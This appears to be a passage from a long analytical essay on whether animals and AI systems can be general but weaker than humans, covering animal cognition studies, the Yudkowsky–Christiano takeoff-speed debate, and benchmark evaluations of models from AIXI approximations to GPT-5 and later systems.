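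Such a pattern can arise without a general ability in several ways. For example, animals may differ in the condition of the whole brain. If faster nerve signals improve every module a little, animals with fast signals will do better at everything, even though each module still does only one job. Banerjee and colleagues accept this, and say that a general factor is compatible with a mind made of specialised parts. Burkart and colleagues describe another possibility, in which abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as an animal grows up. A young animal with a good memory may learn to solve problems sooner, and the practice may then improve its attention. By adulthood, abilities would all be correlated across animals, even without a common cause at the start.

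Burkart and colleagues had anticipated much of this, and they agree that a g factor needs checking against other evidence before anyone calls it general intelligence. There is plenty of such evidence in humans. The average correlation between g and working memory is 0.72, and g predicts school results and success at work better than narrower abilities do. Burkart and colleagues think rodent studies increasingly pass such checks, but they found surprisingly little work of this kind on primates and birds.

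Burkart and colleagues also explain why an animal with many specialised skills could still have general intelligence. Some skills develop automatically, whatever the animal experiences. Others, which they call secondary modules, are learned slowly and deliberately, then become quick and automatic with practice, as reading does in people. A secondary module can look just like an instinct, so a researcher who sees an ape crack a nut without hesitation can't tell from that alone whether the skill is innate or learned. They conclude that the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine both kinds of skill, in proportions that vary widely between species.

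More specifically, animal tests may all measure associative learning, or learning that one thing goes with another. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, mentions this as one of the main criticisms of animal g. It is plausible because simple association tasks count towards the general factor in mice and birds. However, when children had to learn which picture went with a reward, a simple task of this kind, their results were unrelated to their IQ. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that the task may be harder for an animal, which has never seen anything like it and has to work out which features of the situation matter.

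If the critics are right, animal g is probably different from human g, but that would not make animals narrow. An animal that can associate almost any sight with almost any outcome can learn in many situations that evolution never prepared it for, so it has a weak form of general intelligence by the any-breadth bar. Such an animal resembles the simple table-keeping learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above Deep Blue.

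What the pigeons learned to do is better evidence of breadth than the factor analysis of their scores. Wild pigeons don't need to know that a photograph of a particular animal goes with a photograph of a particular food. Some of the birds learned four such pairs in as few as eight sessions, while others had not learned them after 35. The same birds also learned to use a touchscreen and to adjust to a rule that kept reversing. They would have shown just as much breadth if their scores on these tasks had been uncorrelated.

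### Ravens, apes and toddlers

Comparing species on the same wide set of tasks shows breadth more directly. The best-known comparison is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), by Esther Herrmann and colleagues. They tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half on physical and social tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and cause and effect. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else was looking at or trying to do.

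The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans got 59 per cent. The children got about 74 per cent of the social tasks right, and the apes got about half that. At that age, the human lead was mainly social. If humans simply had more of an all-purpose ability, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

The social gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from and communicating with their own species. This objection matters less for the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees matched the children despite having no obvious advantage to offset being tested by humans.

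Pika and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Physical and Social Cognitive Skills*, adapted the same tests for ravens. They raised eight birds by hand and tested them at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old. The ravens performed much like Herrmann's adult chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities, cause and effect, and all the main kinds of social task, but did worse on spatial ones. Most of their skills were already in place at four months.

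Eight hand-raised birds are a small and unusual sample, and two species can get the same score by different methods. The result is still striking, because a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, compared with nearly 400 for a chimpanzee's, and lacks the layered cortex that mammals use for much of their thinking. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and many of its living descendants show no sign of abilities like these. Evolution therefore probably reached this level of breadth at least twice, with differently organised brains. That is mild evidence that a weak general mind doesn't require one particular design.

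These tests are limited evidence of general intelligence because wild ravens and apes already find hidden food, judge which pile is larger and watch what others do every day. An animal could do well on every task with a good collection of specialized modules. General intelligence in the sense used here is judged by performance in domains that evolution did not prepare the animal for, so the pigeons' touchscreen experiments are more relevant than the raven tests, even though ravens are probably cleverer.

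If any breadth counts as general intelligence, the combined evidence is good enough to say that some animals have a weaker form of it. Apes, ravens, dogs, mice and pigeons can all learn things well outside their natural way of life, though all are much less intelligent than people. The uncertainty about g hardly affects this conclusion, because g concerns differences between members of the same species.

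None of these animals matches a chimpanzee in general intelligence, and even the ravens only roughly matched apes on one set of tests. The animal evidence therefore includes no mind between a chimpanzee's and a human's, the kind Yudkowsky's argument allows for.

A human toddler's mind is still growing, so it doesn't show that a mind could stay at an intermediate level of general intelligence. But toddlers do show how little a test of present skills can reveal about what a mind is able to learn. Herrmann and colleagues found that two-and-a-half-year-old children can't do much more with physical objects than chimpanzees can. Within a few years, though, most children can read and do sums, and no chimpanzee can catch up.

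## Why did humans pull so far ahead of apes, and would AI do the same?

Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor only a few million years ago, and their brains still have much the same layout. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon and built nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky and others take this as evidence that the useful part of general intelligence can arrive late and suddenly. If AI develops the same way, a weak general AI might be about as useful to a scientist as a chimpanzee, or it might stay weak only briefly.

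### A small change with a large effect

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that brain size can't be the main reason for the human lead. He puts the human brain at about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, slightly more than the LessWrong entry does. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference is in how the brain processes information.

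That difference can't be very complicated either. Evolution has to build complicated machinery one step at a time, because a gene that helps only in the presence of a second gene will hardly spread until the second is common. It has had only a few hundred thousand generations to do this since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than new organs.

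In a 2021 written discussion, he explained what this suggests about AI. Our ancestors competed at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the brains they evolved could also design a nuclear reactor. He inferred that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must let it learn far more kinds of things. AI developers might come across a similar addition after years of work on systems that lack it. They could then strengthen the new system by adding computers, whereas evolution could not give anyone a brain a hundred times larger.

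The brain's energy use gives another reason to expect rapid improvement. A human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were of little value, evolution would keep the saving and brains would shrink. But brains grew over human evolution, so better ways of thinking must have made a bigger brain more worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a better AI design could be worth running on far more hardware.

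Yudkowsky also asks why only one species dominates by intelligence. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has taken over the world by having the best poison. If each improvement in intelligence were harder to evolve than the last, he argues, other species should have had time to nearly catch up. This argument is less convincing, because humans did have close rivals, such as Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours. They are extinct, possibly in part because of us, so our lead over living species partly reflects which species survived.

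### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered the argument from evolution in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes his answer at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and calls it the changing selection pressures argument.

Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and raising young, which has little to do with doing science, designing technology or adding to a culture. The tasks overlap a little, or humans would never have evolved. But they differ so much that some simple change might make a chimpanzee far better at science, yet evolution would not have selected for it.

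A skill that was nearly useless to an animal's ancestors may quickly become valuable in a new environment, and then it can improve fast. Evolution doesn't develop such skills in advance, because selection favours only traits that are already useful. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even when their group gains a great deal.

A process can therefore make steady progress on whatever it selects for while other abilities improve suddenly. In a later discussion, one participant compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. Anyone who tracked only the physicist's algebra would see a sudden leap, even though years of physics had prepared them for it.

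AI developers, unlike evolution, aim for useful systems from the start. Christiano expects them to notice and build on any partial ability that helps, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. An AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development could then be much more useful than a chimpanzee. He has suggested that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, might conceivably beat humans at it. Chess programs already play far better than people while doing much less computation than an insect's brain. This makes such a mind easier to imagine, but it is weak evidence that one could do science, since chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.

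Christiano argues that if breadth is very valuable, designers will give up speed or low cost to get it as early as they can. The first broadly capable AI should then be a weak general intelligence, less capable than a person. He rejects the picture of early AI as an impaired human who gradually recovers until it crosses a threshold of generality.

Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" in 2021, but he disputed how long such a system would stay weak, because its makers could give it a hundred times more computing power. It might also start with abilities that no early human had, such as writing code. So the two men largely agreed that weak general AI could come first, but disagreed about whether the world would have years to make use of it.

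### How far should the human case move anyone?

Christiano also set a limit on how strongly the rise of humans can support the view that intelligence naturally improves abruptly. Suppose that, if intelligence normally improves smoothly, there is a one-in-three chance that evolution neglected it and then suddenly favoured it, and that this would certainly produce a sudden rise like ours. The rise would then have at least a one-in-three chance of happening even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, so observing it can at most triple the odds that intelligence naturally improves abruptly. Someone who started at even odds should end up no more than 75 per cent confident. If the chance of neglect were only one in ten, the limit would be about 91 per cent.

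Yudkowsky replied that explanations invented to excuse an awkward case often deserve a low starting probability. He also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, because Christiano pointed out that evolution differs from AI research and then returned to smooth progress as the default. He said Christiano's essay didn't explain how ability had grown with effort in human evolution, or how that relationship would change for AI developers. Yudkowsky said he had made that kind of argument, about how ability grows with effort, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

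Yudkowsky has a point, but his own account is mostly qualitative too. He knows that human brains are possible and that evolution reached them without very many genetic changes, but not how much each change added or whether AI developers will follow the same path.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano, tries to avoid this problem with a geometrical argument. Each possible mind is a point on a landscape, and its height is its intelligence. Evolution crosses this landscape in small steps. If those steps took our ancestors up very quickly, the landscape must have cliffs, and AI developers could run into them too. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, are usually trained in small steps as well, each in the direction that improves the network's score fastest. Steering straight towards intelligence might therefore make cliffs easier to find.

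A reader answered that evolution may have gone for ages without favouring intelligence. Once it did, intelligence could have increased at an ordinary, steady rate and still looked fast compared with the hundreds of millions of years before. The objection seems right. A few million years allow many small steps, and the fossil record shows roughly how long the increase took but not how much intelligence each step added.

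### Would developers miss what evolution missed?

Ngo thought Christiano's argument also depended on whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will keep finding the simple changes that would make AI much more powerful. He put the probability of the first at 50 per cent and the second at 30 per cent.

If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 15 per cent. One reader asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress. Ngo answered that the debate had become so detailed that it left out most of what mattered, and that each further level of detail made it less certain they were still discussing the right thing. Another reader thought the first answer was obviously yes, since humans had evolved somehow. Ngo explained that by "simple changes" he meant ones that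 perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce, which is much less time than humans took.

Why humans pulled so far ahead of apes depends on why apes have so little culture. Ngo considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

- Advanced cultural skills may be of little use to an animal whose other abilities are well below ours (40 per cent).
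- They may be useful, but evolution may not select for them directly (45 per cent).
- They may be too complicated for such an animal to evolve (15 per cent).

Research by Lewis and Laland supports the first explanation. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure in a chain of learners comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, and at 99 per cent at the hundredth. A slightly better memory could therefore make culture far more durable. One reader objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to teach than others, such as building a house, so the number of skills a species could pass on might still rise gradually.

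Something similar could happen in AI even if its abilities improve smoothly. A system that gets each step of a job right 95 per cent of the time can work about twice as long before its first mistake as one that manages 90 per cent. AI's usefulness could then rise abruptly without any new kind of intelligence.

The second explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Language is useless to a speaker with no listener, and a listener has to worry about lies, so individuals may gain little from the first steps towards language. But Ngo notes that chimpanzees and other animals do help one another, and such habits can start among relatives and spread. If early culture would have helped chimpanzees even more, it is odd that it never took hold.

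The third possibility would suggest sudden progress in AI even if developers always aimed at usefulness. Human babies learn language remarkably well. If this depends on abilities that had to evolve first, an AI might also gain some skills quickly once it had the abilities those skills require.

### Why good intentions may not be enough

Ngo's second question is whether developers would do better than evolution. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help an ape. AI researchers have also overlooked important ideas. Many lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple networks.

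Developers also don't design a neural network in detail. They choose a task and a training method, and training adjusts the network in ways they understand poorly. They may reward what is easy to measure and hope that broader ability follows, as it did when GPT-3 was trained to predict text. Their aim of building a useful system would then not guide every step of training, which could leave an important ability undeveloped, much as evolution did.

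If hardware and ideas can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power smooths out the effects of missing ideas. But if an idea is worth more on a larger computer, discovering it later makes the eventual jump bigger. Ngo guessed that AI had moved from the first situation towards the second, because newer methods relied less on facts that programmers had written by hand.

A critic replied that evolution was held back by what it selected for, not by how clumsily it searched. On this view, even clumsy developers should make gradual progress as long as they keep judging systems by how useful they are. This is a good answer to the claim that developers are as blind as evolution, because developers can test a system on real work and discard it if it fails. It is a weaker answer to the point about late discoveries, because testing the systems a company has built won't reveal an idea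 it has never tried.

People can also make a weak AI useful by doing whatever it can't. A wild ape has no such help, so it could be brilliant at one thing and still starve because it lacked another ability. In the 2021 discussions, Ngo added that early humans would have risen more gradually if they had lived beside another intelligent species with a culture to learn from. Weak AI can learn from human culture in this way. Yudkowsky agreed that businesses would profit by adding one AI skill to mostly human work, but he expected such uses to change the economy little before AI became strong enough to act without people.

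They disagreed more sharply about science. Ngo doubted that AI without a human-like core of generality would get stuck in the narrow gap between a below-average person and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected it would get stuck below both. He thought GPT-3 knew about more subjects than a below-average person but understood them less deeply. He also thought its ability to rearrange scientific sentences had almost nothing to do with making discoveries.

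### A better brain, or a better memory for what others learned?

In 2023, Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, offered a different explanation of the human rise. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it, and only genes carry improvements to the next generation. Humans also pass on what they learn by teaching one another.

By his rough numbers, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning reaches the next generation, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. A small improvement in the ability to teach and learn could produce this whole speedup at once. The figures treat one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, an equivalence nobody can measure, but the speed difference is so large that the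 conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off.

On this account, AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, which begins with a huge store of human writing. They don't train billions of separate learners, wipe what each has learned and keep only a slightly better starting design. Pope compared worrying about a repeat of human history to worrying that your car will explode because another company once used landmines as hubcaps.

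His comparison fits training better than use. A language model can work something out in one conversation and have no memory of it in the next, much as an ape's discovery can die with the ape. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which suggests that it did have this problem. Developers can save what a model learns and train the next one on it, so not everything is lost. But a system whose many copies could keep and share everything they learned might still get a sudden benefit of the kind Pope describes.

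In 2013, Yudkowsky considered the idea that humans pulled ahead through a one-time gain. Going from passing on none of what people learn to passing on one per cent might help a civilisation far more than going from one per cent to 99. If so, humans have already had most of the benefit, and a smarter AI couldn't repeat our leap over chimpanzees. He replied that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold. People can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another or make a thousand Einsteins, but AIs might be able to do both.

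Pope, too, thought progress could become fast if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expected both changes to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and easier to study in advance on existing systems.

### What each explanation predicts

If humans pulled ahead because each human learns much better than an ape does, AI might stay narrow until someone finds the missing ingredient. Weak general AI would then appear, but it might not stay weak for long because plenty of computing power would already be available. This is closest to Yudkowsky's view.

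If humans pulled ahead of apes because of language, AI is taking a very different route. Our ancestors could already move around, find food and judge one another's moods before they spoke, whereas a language model starts with words. The order in which humans gained abilities is then a poor guide to which abilities will appear together in AI. Ngo thought language was perhaps the best candidate for a single simple task that could lead to AGI, though he expected language models to run short of training text.

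If accumulated culture made the difference, a model trained on human writing should be useful early and improve fairly steadily as it gets better at using that writing. Progress could speed up later, when AIs begin adding to that culture faster than people do. Early humans, by contrast, had little culture to draw on, so being good at learning from others gave them little advantage, and without good learners little culture accumulated.

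These explanations don't exclude one another. The clearest sign that culture matters is how much humans achieved after their brains reached modern form. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. People kept evolving, but many of the known changes concern things like digesting milk. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong discussion, separates a person's potential to learn from their ability once fully educated. Prehistoric and modern people may have similar potential, but modern people have far greater ability when there are tools to use.

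Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. As Yudkowsky notes, chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But the toddlers' lead over apes on social tasks suggests that learning from others comes first. The best reading is that a modest improvement in individuals' ability to learn made culture possible, and culture then produced most of the visible gains. Language models already have access to human culture, so this reading favours Christiano's view of how soon AI becomes useful. It leaves open whether current models also have the necessary ability to learn as individuals.

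### One example, and several ways to time it

Human evolution shows that a mind can become vastly more capable within a few million years, without a brain a hundred times larger. But it is a single case, so it is much weaker evidence about what usually happens. And if intelligence had not evolved on Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it, so the fact that it did evolve is little evidence of how hard it was.

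Other evolutionary leaps might help answer these questions, but there are few good examples. Ngo mentions the origin of many-celled life and the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared. He also considers invasive species and runaway sexual selection, as in the peacock's tail, but thinks these are better described as changes in what evolution was selecting for.

Comparing living species also makes the jump look more abrupt than it was, because every species between us and our common ancestor with chimpanzees is extinct. *Homo erectus*, which Yudkowsky has described as a slightly worse human, appeared about 1.8 million years ago, more than a third of the way back to early *Australopithecus*, which lived roughly five million years ago. If *Homo erectus* was a weak general intelligence, that stage took up a large part of the time since then.

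How long this would take for AI depends on whether one counts generations or genetic changes. At 20 years per generation, 1.8 million years is about 90,000 generations, far more rounds of trial and error than any company will run with full-sized models. But the genetic changes that mattered may have been few, and a research team might make a comparable change in an afternoon. Nobody knows how to convert either count into years of AI research.

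## Have AI systems already been general but weaker than humans?

Since 2009, several AI systems have been broad in what they could learn or do but much less capable overall than an ordinary person. The best examples are the language models of roughly 2020 to 2025, though even those were never weak at everything. These systems are much easier to examine than *Homo erectus*, which may also have been a weak general intelligence but can't be tested.

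### A program that could learn small games

AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every model a computer could run, would need unlimited computing power. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a simplified version that could run on an ordinary workstation. The program used only models that predict what comes next from a limited stretch of recent history, and it gave simpler models more weight. To choose an action, it simulated hundreds or thousands of possible futures and picked the action with the highest average reward.

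The researchers gave the program nine problems without explaining any of them. It sent each action as a string of ones and zeros, received another string encoding what it could see and how much reward it had earned, and had to work out the rest. The problems included a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent, and a form of poker with only three cards. With enough practice, the program came close to the best possible play on eight of the nine.

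The ninth was a version of Pac-Man in which the player senses only its immediate surroundings. The program learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

Its main weakness was slow learning. It needed half a million moves, or at least 100,000 games, to learn to play noughts and crosses well against an opponent that moved at random. According to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter report on the same project, the hardest part was learning not to lose immediately by making an illegal move. The person in Ruthenis's example, who hears the rules and thinks for an hour, would need no practice. That comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the program the rules, but a person who hadn't been told them either would surely discover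 within a few games that you can't play on a filled square.

The program also started from scratch on each problem, and the researchers adjusted its settings each time. They thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. Like Legg and Hutter's table-keeping learner, it met the any-breadth bar for weak general intelligence, but it fell far short of a chimpanzee.

### Gato and GPT-3

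In 2022, DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network trained on 604 tasks, mostly by imitating specialist programs. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On about 450 of the tasks, it scored at least half as well as the expert it had copied.

Half an expert's score is a generous pass mark. More importantly, nearly all of Gato's breadth came from tasks it had already been trained on. When DeepMind tried it on a few new tasks, its earlier training helped it learn some faster but not others. Gato therefore showed that one network can hold many skills, but it is weaker evidence that such a network can learn new ones.

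GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a better candidate because OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing rather than preparing it for particular tasks. It could translate, answer general-knowledge questions, write stories and do sums, often after seeing only a few examples in the user's request. It could also use a made-up word in a sensible sentence when given the definition.

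GPT-3's arithmetic was like weak general intelligence on a small scale. In OpenAI's tests, it got all the two-digit additions right, about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones, a quarter of the four-digit ones and a tenth of the five-digit ones. The accuracy of a mind that can handle only simple problems should fall like this as problems get harder. People also make more mistakes in mental arithmetic as sums get longer, but they can use pencil and paper and the method they learned at school.

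### Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5 against an educated adult

By 2023, language models conversed well enough to unsettle experts. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote that year that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk with us. The most detailed attempt to compare such systems with people came in 2025.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of their abilities and their skill at each. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities fit together, and measures them with tests adapted from psychology. Each ability is worth ten points.

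| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Fourati's stricter calculation, described earlier, started from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than this table gives.

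GPT-4 scored well on knowledge in fields from physics to art history, but zero on reasoning about new problems. General intelligence is supposed to be the ability to deal with what a mind wasn't prepared for, so if that zero is right, GPT-4 was closer to a talking encyclopedia than to a weak general intelligence. The zero seems too harsh, though, since GPT-4 could often follow an argument or write a short program that nobody had written before. A test with a pass mark can miss weak abilities, which are the ones that matter in judging whether a system was a weak general intelligence.

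GPT-5 is a better example. It got full marks in mathematics and most of the points for solving new problems. The points it lost included the one for adaptation, which tests whether someone can work out an unstated rule from feedback alone. For example, in the Wisconsin card-sorting test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 also scored zero for storing memories, so it failed both parts that most directly test learning from experience.

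These totals don't show how GPT-5 compares with an ordinary person. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent means mastery of everything they test, which is more than most graduates could manage. Their sample questions include finding the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and solving a calculus problem. Most adults would lose points on those but make them up on memory and vision. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says more generally that existing efforts to measure such progress lack robust comparisons with human performance.

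The weights are also open to dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that basing the list of abilities on an existing theory stops AI researchers from changing the list to suit themselves. But they still have to decide how to adapt each test to a machine and how much each ability should count. Speed counts as much as reasoning, for example, and part of the speed score depends on how fast a system can move a mouse pointer.

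Fourati supports the stricter score of 24 per cent for GPT-5 by pointing to ARC-AGI-2, a newer version of Chollet's visual puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent on it, much closer to 24 than to the higher score of 58. This is weak support, because percentages from different tests are not on the same scale. An easier set of puzzles would have favoured the higher score.

### Does "Emerging AGI" mean weaker than a human?

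In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates a system's generality and performance separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* summarises the performance levels:

- Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: better than 90 per cent of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: better than 99 per cent of them
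- Superhuman: better than everyone

A narrow system can reach a high level. AlphaGo, for example, counts as a virtuoso narrow AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table, which lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as "Emerging AGI" and competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

"Emerging AGI" differs from weak general intelligence because the scale compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, and most people are unskilled at most things. Someone who has never studied Portuguese, tax law or programming counts as unskilled at all three. A system that did somewhat better than that person at each would still only be "emerging". It could outperform any one ordinary person on most tasks and still be at the lowest level, because it would be worse than a typical translator at translating and a typical lawyer at law.

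This explains how people could look at the same chatbot in 2023 and disagree about whether it had reached human level. It was weak compared with a professional in each field, but already strong at text-only tasks compared with one person asked to work in all those fields.

### The argument that general intelligence has already arrived

Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models with ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than a modern computer, but it could repeat instructions and choose between them, which made it more flexible than earlier machines. People now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The article argues that people will likewise look back on these models as the first true AGIs, even though later systems will be much better.

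This analogy uses real machines to make Yudkowsky's claim that generality can arrive long before strength. ENIAC shows that a machine can be general and weak, but it doesn't show that language models are general. Engineers can check whether a computer is general-purpose because they know which instructions make it so, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for minds.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made the stronger claim that AI had already reached human level. Erika Johnson describes their three levels of evidence in a University of California article about their work. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle one requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific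 discoveries, which few people ever make. By this account, leading models already met the lower two.

Most people would fail the middle level, so a system that passes it is not weak in every respect. But all three levels concern what a system can do at its best, and a model could win an olympiad medal and still be unable to count the people in a photograph. *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that the article shifts from general intelligence to AGI. That matters because a weak system could have general intelligence without being an AGI, if AGI has to match people at almost everything.

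### One factor across models

Krakauer found that a single factor explained most of the differences between language models' test scores. That factor may simply reflect the size of the training run. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and others, which found that a variety of abilities correlated strongly with the computing power used in training.

The results of Kelly and colleagues show that such a factor reveals little about any one system. The models' rankings by how consistently they answered the mathematical questions and the visual ones have a correlation of about 0.9, so a model that was strong at one was usually strong at the other. Yet all 18 models did worse on the visual questions, some by more than 40 percentage points. The models can therefore differ from one another along something close to a single scale even though each one's abilities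 are uneven.

### Knowledge in place of learning ability

People who doubt that language models are general often say that the models have extensive knowledge but learn poorly. Performance depends on both, and extensive knowledge can make up for a mediocre ability to learn. That knowledge can include methods as well as facts. A model trained on millions of worked solutions also acquires knowledge of how to set up a physics problem or find a bug in a program, so it can seem clever in a field where it is only drawing on its training.

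Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, warned that ordinary benchmarks make it hard to see how general a system is. Like Chollet, they argued that developers can achieve a high score by using more data and computing power. Under their alternative, the g-index, a system writes a small program for each task. The score accounts for how much training the system needed and how different the task is from anything in that training.

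GPT-5 fits this picture well. It scored nine points out of ten for knowledge and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model without long-term memory can reread a long record of its earlier work whenever necessary, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. They warn that such workarounds take a lot of computing power, fail on work that takes weeks, and create a "brittle illusion of general capability".

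"Illusion" is too strong a word when the workaround succeeds, since people use diaries and libraries without being thought less intelligent. A stronger objection is that a workaround may fail suddenly when the job becomes too big for it. A person who has spent a month in a new office has learned who to ask, which rules matter and what went wrong last time, often without writing any of it down. A model that depends on notes will miss whatever nobody thought to record.

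Defenders of the models reply that developers have seldom aimed for data efficiency. A program that learns chess by playing against itself can easily generate as many games as its developers want, so they have little reason to make it learn from only a thousand. Larger networks also tend to learn more from the same amount of data. Game-playing networks are often around a hundred times smaller than language models, and by very rough estimates language models are still ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain. On this view, today's slow learning partly reflects developers' spending choices.

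That is a good reason not to treat slow learning as a permanent limit of neural networks, but it doesn't show that existing systems learn quickly. A person still improves far more than a program does in the first thousand games of Go. The estimates of brain size also compare things that may not be equivalent. A fair comparison should count what evolution built into the human brain, which would narrow the gap by an amount nobody can calculate.

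Even if the critics are right, a system that learns slowly can still be general, though weaker than a person. GPT-3 needed an enormous amount of training text, but afterwards it could pick up a new word or a simple pattern from a few examples in almost any subject. The objection is a stronger argument against calling such systems human-level than against calling them weak general intelligences.

### Are they only recombining familiar patterns?

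A more serious objection is that the models don't deal with new problems, because they match each one to a pattern they have already seen. Matching patterns can produce misleading scores. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a program of about 960 lines could beat the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common kinds of question, such as finding the next number in a series, and could do nothing else.

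This theory predicts some of the mistakes that Kelly and colleagues recorded. When one important detail of a famous riddle was changed, a model would sometimes give the textbook answer to the original. These mistakes and cases where a model accepted a false premise together made up about 8 per cent of the wrong answers. Smaller models sometimes worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one, which looks more like carelessness than a lack of understanding.

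Recent mathematics is harder for the theory to explain. In 2026, AI systems helped to produce computer-checked proofs on two of the most famous problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem (whether the equations of fluid flow can break down) and the Riemann hypothesis (how prime numbers are distributed). Those proofs could not have been in any model's training data, because nobody had written them. Even if the systems only combined familiar steps in a new order, most human mathematicians do the same. "Recombining known patterns" is not a weakness if it includes work that the best human experts had failed to do for generations.

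Ruthenis could still be right that training models to reason won't help them much in subjects where answers are hard to check. The claim that models only recombine patterns is false for mathematics but may be partly true for those subjects.

### Famous theorems and coffee mugs

Kelly and colleagues compare those achievements with performance on questions such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Their test has 136 groups of four questions, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try. But on average, those models answered all four questions correctly on all four tries in 86 per cent of the groups.

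Much of that fall occurs because even a small error rate adds up over sixteen answers. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, got 97.8 per cent right on a single try. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got sixteen in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time. It managed 92.4 per cent, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in a few questions. It got about one question in fifty wrong nearly every time and was very reliable on the rest.

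Weaker models were much less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the bottom of the table, answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try but passed only 19 per cent of the groups. It could answer at least one question in nearly every group. So it had some ability of almost every kind the researchers tested, but most of those abilities were unreliable, which is another way for a broad system to be weak.

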